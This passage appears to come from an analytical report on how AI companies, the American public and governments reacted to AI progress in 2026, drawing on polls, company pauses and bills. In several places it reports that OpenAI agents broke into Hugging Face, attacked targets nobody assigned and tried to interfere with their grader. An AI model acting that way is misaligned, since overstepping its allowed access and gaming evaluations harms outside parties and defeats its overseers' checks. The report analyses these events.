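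The companies' record on other promises is mixed. Anthropic abandoned its pledge to pause before it had to honour it in public. OpenAI said it would resume the training it paused in September only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and outsiders can't tell whether it met that condition. Anthropic's promise to extend its delay if necessary comes due in January. Anthropic's lobbying is also in tension with its appeals. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company's leaked draft bill was "not clearly superior to passing nothing", because it would have overridden so much state law.

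### What caused the alarm

The order of events suggests that capability led Anthropic and OpenAI to restrict access to models, while accidents led them to interrupt training. In April Anthropic restricted access to a model because it was so capable, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2 seven years earlier. Neither company is known to have slowed its training because of capability alone. Both interrupted training in August, within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's disclosure of its own incidents. OpenAI did so again in September after another model misbehaved.

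Amodei's statements changed in the same way. In June he argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for faster government action because models had gone in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. That same month, according to techtrenches.dev, Anthropic pledged to slow down only if every rival did too. By September he was calling for an immediate slowdown and had committed Anthropic to its first step without waiting for anyone else.

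He gave two reasons for the change. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The agents had gone after targets nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to interfere with the system grading them. He admitted that the damage was minimal, but feared that agents with similar motives and greater ability could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

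The two reasons arose together, so nobody can say which would have been enough on its own. They also depend on each other, because the Hugging Face break-in took agents that were both capable enough to do it and badly behaved enough to try. The break-in was an accident, but it also showed people inside the companies what their systems could now do, so Sutskever could fairly claim it as a case of AI becoming visibly more powerful. But if every frightening accident counts in his favour, his prediction becomes hard to distinguish from the ordinary one that companies take more care after something goes wrong.

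Pachocki's essay is the best evidence that improving capabilities caused concern independently of accidents. He mentions the break-in only as an example of how training can fail to generalise. His main reasons for concern are internal results that led him to expect continued rapid progress and the growing difficulty of checking what models are thinking. The employees who spoke to Mills also described breakthroughs that had shocked them. But neither source explains why OpenAI paused when it did, and the company linked its September pause to a specific incident.

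Anthropic's November delay is better evidence that the company stayed cautious after earlier incidents than that capability alone led it to slow training. Amodei insists that no incident or credible concern about one caused the delay. But Anthropic made the decision after a summer of incidents, and after he had told every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it. A company that raises its standards after an accident can truthfully say a few months later that no new accident made it wait.

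Outside pressure probably affected the timing of the public statements more than the decision to pause. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) connects Amodei's essay with the outrage that followed Coxon's resignation a few days earlier. Congressional elections were less than two months away, and Berkowitz suggested in his next article that putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. This pressure helps explain why the leaders of four rival companies agreed within nine hours, but it cannot explain OpenAI's August pauses or Pachocki's essay, which came before the resignation became news. Altman also said that OpenAI had been discussing the pace of development for weeks.

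Commercial interest is harder to separate from the other causes because it can favour either racing or slowing down. In February it favoured racing, and Anthropic declined to promise a pause that might leave it behind. By September slowing down carried less commercial risk for the leaders. Alberto observes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI were so far ahead that others would struggle to catch up. Anthropic's February policy had left open a pause if it had a significant lead, and the company delayed pretraining when many people thought it was winning. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra also has a commercial explanation, since few businesses would pay for an agent that exceeds its instructions.

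The companies' leaders had been warning of human extinction for three years, but competition had mostly prevailed over their warnings. The situation changed in the summer of 2026, when the companies' own agents began to break into other people's computers.

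## Whether the public grew more alarmed

Most Americans were already uneasy about AI before those break-ins. Their concern rose sharply in 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, but has not risen steadily since, even though models have improved a great deal. Only polls that repeat the same question can show a trend, and Our World in Data notes that such polls are rare.

### A jump in 2023, then a plateau

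Since 2021 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited. The party figures come from Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), and the age figures come from McClain and Park's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

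| Survey | All adults | Democrats | Republicans | Under 30 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 31 | 45 | 31 | 43 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 31 | 45 | 29 | 45 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 46 | 59 | 42 | 61 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 46 | 55 | 39 | 59 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 51 | 50 | 47 | 56 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 56 | 49 | 55 | 59 |

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so few people had used it much by the December survey. Over the next eight months, concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group and by about the same amount in both parties. One would expect such an even rise if a new technology had startled everyone at once. But the open letter in favor of a pause and the statement on extinction came out in the same months, so warnings may have contributed as much as ChatGPT did.

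Concern among all adults has since stayed within two points of 51%. The time horizons of the leading models grew more than tenfold between March 2025 and May 2026, while Pew's figure rose from 50% in June 2025 to 52% in June 2026.

Pew's question measures the balance between concern and excitement, so someone who was mildly worried in 2023 and terrified in 2026 would give the same answer both times. Two other survey series keep changing, but not in step with AI capability. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026.

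The polling company YouGov asks people how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race. In 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned. By late 2024, after a year and a half of rapid progress in AI, the share had fallen about ten points to 36% of 1,110 adults, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. It then rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% that June (YouGov, 2025).

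These figures are limited evidence against Sutskever's prediction, which depends on people seeing AI's power. Gallup's survey suggests that many had not noticed it. In 2026, as in 2023, Americans rated AI worse than people at every task the survey covered in both years. Over those three years, the share who thought AI was a worse driver fell by only seven percentage points, and the share who thought it gave worse medical advice fell by five. Most of the recent progress was in software, mathematics and hacking, which few people see.

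People who use AI a lot have probably seen more of its progress, but they are generally less worried about AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, found that 29% of heavy users expected AI to affect the United States badly over the next ten years, compared with 54% of those who had not used it in the past month. Heavy users may have liked AI to begin with. YouGov found the opposite pattern for extinction in 2023, when 63% of frequent users were concerned about it, compared with 37% of people who never used AI. Experience may make people less worried about AI in general and more worried about extinction, but the two surveys are three years apart and neither shows that using AI changed anyone's mind.

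### The polls of autumn 2026

The AP-NORC Center polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slowdown. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, as did 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. About as many said the same of protecting workers.

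Americans had given answers similar to the 64% even before the alarming summer that seems to explain it. In February, 63% told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026)). A May poll put the figure at 71%, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Pew also let people say they were not sure, and 16% did; among the rest, 75% said "too quickly". Because the questions were worded differently, we can't tell whether the true figure rose or fell, but nothing suggests a large jump.

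Answers about human survival depend even more on the wording. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults on 13–15 September, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults on 9–13 October, only 33% called the risk of extinction high. Someone who thought the chance was one in ten could be concerned and call the risk moderate but not high.

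Quinnipiac's poll allows a better comparison because it repeated a question from March. In September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same share as in March. The break-ins and the calls for a slowdown came between the two polls, so the result is good evidence that they did not worsen people's general opinion of AI. It is weaker evidence about fear of catastrophe, which the question did not mention.

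Fear of AI ending humanity rose among liberals but not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this grew from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

Outside the United States, the evidence consists mostly of one-off polls. Pew Research Center found less concern than in the United States in many of the 24 other countries where it asked about AI, but Britons are about as worried as Americans. In December 2025, 75% of the 1,287 British adults YouGov polled were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports that worry had grown by September 2026, after a week of public warnings. In a June survey by Britain's official statistics agency (ONS, 2026), the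 harms Britons most expected in their own lives were difficulty in telling whether news was fake, mentioned by 81%, and the use of personal data without consent, mentioned by 77%.

### What people are worried about

Party politics explains much of the change since 2024. In Pew's polls, concern rose by ten points among Democrats over those two years and fell by six among Republicans. Since 2023, opinion has changed most at the political extremes, with concern rising 18 points among liberal Democrats and falling 14 among conservative Republicans. Both groups could use the same models, so capability alone cannot explain this political division, which Grace had warned about. President Trump opposes a slowdown and has called warnings about AI a "hoax", which may have reassured his supporters and alarmed his opponents.

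More people worry about jobs. Pew found that the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Among adults under 30 it rose from 61% to 73%, which may help explain why their general concern about AI kept rising while older people's did not. This worry is partly about capability, since AI has to be able to do a job to replace the person doing it. But people who think AI will take their jobs may want retraining or a tax on AI companies rather than more careful development.

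Opposition to data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, has the weakest connection with AI's power. Annenberg ran surveys in February–March and June–July 2026, interviewing 1,241 people both times. Across the full samples, opposition to new data centres in respondents' area rose from 49% to 61%, while the share expecting AI to harm the country went from 42% to 39%, a change that could be due to chance. People can object to a data centre because of their electricity bills even if they don't think AI is powerful. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll in which 29% named electricity costs as their biggest concern and 21% named job losses.

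Accidents may have made people worry more about hacking. In the October poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Hacking ranked first among the listed risks and jobs second, at 65%, while 57% called AI bad for society overall. The summer's break-ins were still recent, but hacking might have ranked first anyway, because criminals have hacked computers for decades. Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to do harm or AI agents doing harm on their own. Even after the summer's incidents, 52% chose humans and 33% chose the agents.

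The public's fear of AI also predates the accidents. AI entered the top ten for the first time in Chapman University's 2026 annual survey of what Americans fear, for which the university had collected answers in the spring. Fear of AI harming the political process ranked third and fear of AI hurting the economy ranked seventh, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026).

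### Whether warnings work

Experiments can separate the effect of warnings from that of other events. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain and published the results in 2025 in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them more throughout. So warnings can raise alarm, at least for the length of a survey. But the experiments did not test Sutskever's claim, because participants read about AI instead of seeing what it could do.

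People's response to a warning also depends on who gives it. The consultancy Engagious (2026) tested the argument that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei do. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Distrust may limit the argument's effect on everyone, since 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

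Engagious also found that people supported six proposed policies, including a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Demand for regulation is therefore poor evidence of alarm. In Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. Sutskever's prediction that the public will want "to do something" has come true in the limited sense that most people want more regulation, but most already wanted it before AI became as capable as it is now.

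### Votes, protests and use

Most voters who expect AI to cause human extinction do not rank it among their most important issues. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In it, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but left AI out of their top two, which leaves about 2% who expected extinction and included it. That is about 7% of those who expected extinction, barely more than the 6% among all voters.

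Some of these voters may have said "likely" without thinking much about it. Others may believe it but see nothing they can do. A truck driver told the Associated Press that he feared losing his job to self-driving trucks and that he had no way to control where AI was heading.

Worry did not stop people from taking up AI. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of adults had used a major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. Use may have slipped later. In Annenberg's surveys, the share who used AI almost every day fell from 22% to 16% between late winter and summer 2026. It fell in every age group, so students' summer holidays can't fully explain the drop. Opinions of AI's effect on the country did not get worse over the same months, so fear is not an obvious explanation either. King's College London's *Over 40% of people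 are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 42% of people in Britain said they deliberately limited their use, mostly over privacy and security.

Protests against AI's dangers have been modest. A photograph in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) showed a small group with signs outside City Hall when the New York City Council held a hearing on AI safety in October 2026. Data centres have drawn much broader opposition. In the October poll, 72% of Americans, including 58% of Republicans, opposed building one in their own community.

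Data centres also brought AI into several major races in the November 2026 midterm elections. The polls before the vote give little reason to think that AI decided any of them. The 6% who ranked it highly in June could have decided a very close race if they had all favoured one side, and their number may have grown after the summer. But voters who feared AI had no obvious party to choose. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Even if a candidate lost because of a data centre, the voters responsible may have been concerned about their electricity bills rather than AI.

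## How governments have reacted

Sutskever expected governments and voters to want "to do something" once AI became visibly more powerful. Governments became alarmed in 2023, but over models that now look weak. Their alarm faded in 2025 while models improved, then returned in 2026. Since then they have mostly made statements and reached agreements that companies can break without penalty.

### Alarm over weak models

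OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. That July, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test their models before release and let outsiders test them too. On 30 October, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about a fifth of that amount, so Biden was preparing for models more powerful than any he could have seen.

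Demonstrations had helped to persuade Biden. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog, and had heard software that can clone a voice from three seconds of speech. This supports Sutskever's view that people need to see AI for themselves. But Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, and Reed said the film gave the president plenty more to worry about.

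Two days after the order, Britain opened the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The declaration was not binding, but Britain and the United States also set up institutes to test frontier models, and both institutes still exist under other names.

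The European Commission's 2021 draft of the EU AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models such as GPT-4. Lawmakers wrote most of the rules for these models after ChatGPT appeared, and the Act became law in August 2024. This is the clearest case of a visible advance in AI leading to a binding law, although the lawmakers were adding to an existing bill.

### Stronger models and calmer governments

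President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. On the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best. A week later Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry, meaning that American companies had to compete harder. The advance did alarm the US government, but its concern was falling behind in AI.

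In February world leaders met in Paris for a successor to the Bletchley summit. Vice President JD Vance told them he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement. Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In November the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act.

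If growing power were enough to alarm governments, they should have been more worried in 2025 than in 2023. Even if AI still did not look powerful in 2025, as Sutskever could reply, it looked more powerful than it had in 2023. He could more plausibly point to the change of American president. Republicans had promised to repeal Biden's order in their 2024 platform, before the models of 2025 existed, so the repeal shows little about how officials responded to those models. But the change of president does not explain Europe, where Macron and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, held the same offices in both years and put more weight on investment as AI improved. In those two years no catastrophe had happened, and Europe had fallen further behind the United States and China.

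### Washington after Mythos

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for AI legislation. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the White House asked lawmakers to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. None of these aims deals with the risk of people losing control of AI.

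Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos Preview the next month. In June Amodei wrote that the model had proved "beyond doubt" that AI was a tool of national strategic consequence, and that many policymakers were becoming more willing to act. He credited an executive order by Trump with moving "incrementally" towards a larger role for government, but thought such steps lagged AI by at least a year. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) reports that by early September the White House had a voluntary framework under which the government could examine new models for up to 30 days before release. The framework may be stricter in practice. Hashim, Irwin and Ford write in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that a bill requiring government approval for each release would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

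If Mythos prompted these steps, as Amodei implies, they are the best evidence for Sutskever's claim about governments. An administration that had dismissed talk of safety took a closer interest in frontier models after the abilities of one of them became clear. But Amodei stands to benefit from presenting his company's model as a turning point, and the government had been testing some OpenAI and Anthropic models, by agreement with the companies, since 2024.

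Officials also reacted to capability alone in early December. Hashim and colleagues report that, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed discoveries that bear on cryptography, the National Security Agency urged "immediate" action to upgrade the standards that protect data. The White House played the discoveries down, saying they posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The two positions are compatible, since replacing encryption takes years and has to start before anyone can break it. However, the agency gave advice only on defending computers and asked nothing of the companies that had built the models.

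### After the break-ins

Congress first responded to the Hugging Face break-in quickly, with a House bill on 23 July that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Wider alarm came only in September. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) ties it to warnings that week from Anthropic insiders, including Jacob Coxon. Senators of both parties also demanded information from OpenAI about the break-in, which was by then two months old (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*). Congress is away for most of August, which explains part of the delay, but the warning from Coxon, a frightened employee, seems to have moved more politicians than the break-in did.

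The Week reports that Trump called the warnings "a hoax" and, citing China, said that "whoever wins with AI wins". Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said that the industry could regulate itself. Vance said, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop", and argued that the companies already had the power to prevent a disaster.

Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities, set up internal safety teams, work with outside auditors and form independent committees to oversee those teams. Trump called the accord morally binding, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, but it has no legal force. Trump is hostile to regulation, but three years of AI progress led him to seek roughly the same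 promises that Biden obtained in July 2023, when GPT-4 was new. Those promises also included outside testing.

Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its stated purpose is to keep America ahead in superintelligence, so the officials who check whether AI companies are being cautious are also responsible for helping them win.

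The force met the companies on 3 December and agreed some dates. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* says that by the end of the year each company is to hire an external auditor and announce how it will prevent its models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", as happened in July. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same day. Outsiders will be able to check whether a company has named an auditor, but will find it much harder to judge controls that the company designs for itself.

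Trump also discussed AI with China's leader, Xi Jinping, and iDNES.cz reports that they agreed on the need for safety measures. On 25 September the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. The two governments first held talks on AI in May 2024, and in November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. The channel could help prevent either country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not limit what they build.

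### What binds anyone

The table sorts the main responses of 2026 by how much they oblige anyone to do.

| Response | Kind | Under way before Mythos? |
|---|---|---|
| Trump dismisses the warnings as a hoax | Words | No |
| Senators demand action after the November report on staff fears | Words | Some had demanded it earlier |
| White House reviews new models before release | Voluntary | Partly; testing agreements date from 2024 |
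| White House accord | Voluntary | No, but it resembles promises made in 2023 |
| US–China channel and dialogue | Voluntary | Partly; talks began in 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Yes |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Binding | Passed in early 2026 |
| EU enforcement powers over general-purpose models | Binding | Yes; the date was set in 2024 |
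| Commerce Department rule on renting restricted chips to Chinese developers | Binding | No |
| SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills | Binding only if passed | Not in their present form |

Almost every binding limit on American AI companies was in place or in preparation before the models and accidents that caused the alarm of 2026. California's law took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's law, signed in December 2025, has similar aims. Amodei calls all three state laws transparency legislation. He says Anthropic supported such laws because stricter rules might have missed AI's dangers while those were still unclear.

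These laws make companies disclose more but do not let a state stop a model. A violation in California carries a penalty of up to $1 million. In the summer, Anthropic was earning $65 billion a year, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

The EU can do more. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself, order a company to withdraw the model from the European market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue, which would be nearly $2 billion for that same company. But the Act covers models that companies offer in Europe, and the models that most alarmed employees in November had not been released anywhere.

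### Why Congress has not acted

By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills, some to regulate AI and others to help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The two had called for licensing the developers of advanced models in September 2023, so the panic brought attention to people who had wanted regulation for years. House Democrats asked Speaker Johnson to cancel a planned recess, but elections were seven weeks away, and Everett and Gold (2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*) described the window for acting before them as "essentially shut".

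The Democrats won those elections by 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup also cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Some of those voters were probably thinking of electricity bills, but the new majority has reason to treat the result as a mandate to regulate AI.

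Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so the Democrats will need four Republicans. If Trump vetoes a bill, overriding him takes two thirds of each chamber, so they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Some Republicans are sympathetic, but far fewer than that. Senator John Kennedy proposed his own bill for a kill switch, and Representative Nathaniel Moran co-chairs a new AI safety caucus with two Democrats.

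The majority is also divided over who should be in charge of AI policy. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their own authority. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer kept his post as Democratic leader against a challenge from Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. AP reports that lawmakers have not agreed whether a federal law should override state laws. The industry wants a single set of rules, while the states' supporters fear that a weak federal law would cancel stronger state laws.

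House Republicans hoped to settle AI regulation before they lost their majority on 3 January. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that Representative Jay Obernolte wanted to pass a bill from the summer that would establish CAISI in law and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 to develop and test safety rules. Vedomosti's headline describes this as an attempt to lock in weak regulation.

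### The November report and the new bills

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic doubted that their strongest models could be released safely. Mills (2026), in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*, collected the response from senators. Mark Kelly, a Democrat, wanted independent examiners inside the companies at once. Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, asked for a pause in advanced AI development. Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to put the matter off until the next year. In the House, Greg Casar said that the public deserved to hear from the employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too...*

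Much as Sutskever predicted, these politicians were responding to a gap between what models could do and what people could control, rather than to a new accident. But they had not seen the models and relied on anonymous employees. The lawmakers quoted were also all Democrats or their allies, and a Republican who distrusts AI companies or the press could dismiss the same report.

Two strong bills appeared within ten days of the report. The report can't have caused them, because drafting takes longer than that and the sponsors of one had already published an outline. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act the most serious proposals so far. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Amodei had asked for such a power in June, modeled on the Federal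 Aviation Administration's power to ground unsafe aircraft.

MONITOR would make developers obtain a licence for each advanced model. FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards. SAFE, the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before employees use them. It is also the first bill to deal with pacing directly, since it would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models grow more capable and require people to oversee AI research.

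Most of SAFE would take effect 18 months after it became law, though the government could order an emergency halt almost immediately. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, models would be able to complete tasks about 23 times as long by the end of those 18 months.

### Rivalry, money and slow institutions

Officials who oppose regulation usually mention China first. Johnson said that hasty rules would lose "the race to China", and a country that slows down alone does risk falling behind. But Trump's chip policy fits this argument badly, because a government that put the race above everything else would have been slow to sell chips to China. In December 2025 his administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped.

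Rivalry with China has made it easier for Congress to agree on limiting China's AI than on limiting America's, though alarm about AI's power can be a reason to limit either. In November a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with China led Johnson and Jeffries to support chip restrictions in the annual defence bill. The Commerce Department also closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in other countries.

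The economy may matter as much to Trump. According to AP, he sees the AI industry as driving the stock market. Companies are building data centres on such a scale that a slowdown could hurt investors, construction workers and suppliers long before anyone could see what disaster it had prevented.

Amodei blames slow institutions, comparing governments to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. He writes that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the years Congress can take to pass a law. He also defends officials who waited, because AI looked like the latest consumer app to anyone who considered only what it could do in 2023 or 2024, and rules written then might have been useless. This is Sutskever's argument applied to lawmakers. They face what Amodei calls the Collingridge dilemma,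 in which people learn what a technology will do only when it has become hard to control.

### Planning for the day after

AI executives expect a disaster to make Congress act, which their warnings have not done. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported on 9 October that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through how the public and politicians would turn on them after a catastrophe. They thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told her they expected a major event within six to 12 months. OpenAI replied that it prepares for many scenarios and does not treat them as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

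According to Curi, the executives believed that regulation had no chance of passing at that time. They were racing to educate members of Congress so they could shape the laws politicians would turn to after a disaster. This may be prudent, since rules written in a panic are often bad, but it also gives companies that may have caused the disaster a head start in drafting the response.

The planners assumed that Democrats would then move fast to shut AI down but run into obstacles. One obstacle is that anyone can download powerful open-weight models, and no American law can recall the copies. Curi describes a hacker who allegedly used Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, to steal the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. The hacker then asked Anthropic's Claude Code where to sell it. Many security experts think that only defensive AI can stop such attacks, which would give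 governments another reason to keep building it.

A Democratic aide told Curi that the parties had cooperated in the financial crisis of 2008 and during Covid. Congress passed a $700 billion rescue for the banks only 18 days after Lehman Brothers collapsed. But in those weeks it mostly spent money, and it did not pass the main law restraining the banks until July 2010.
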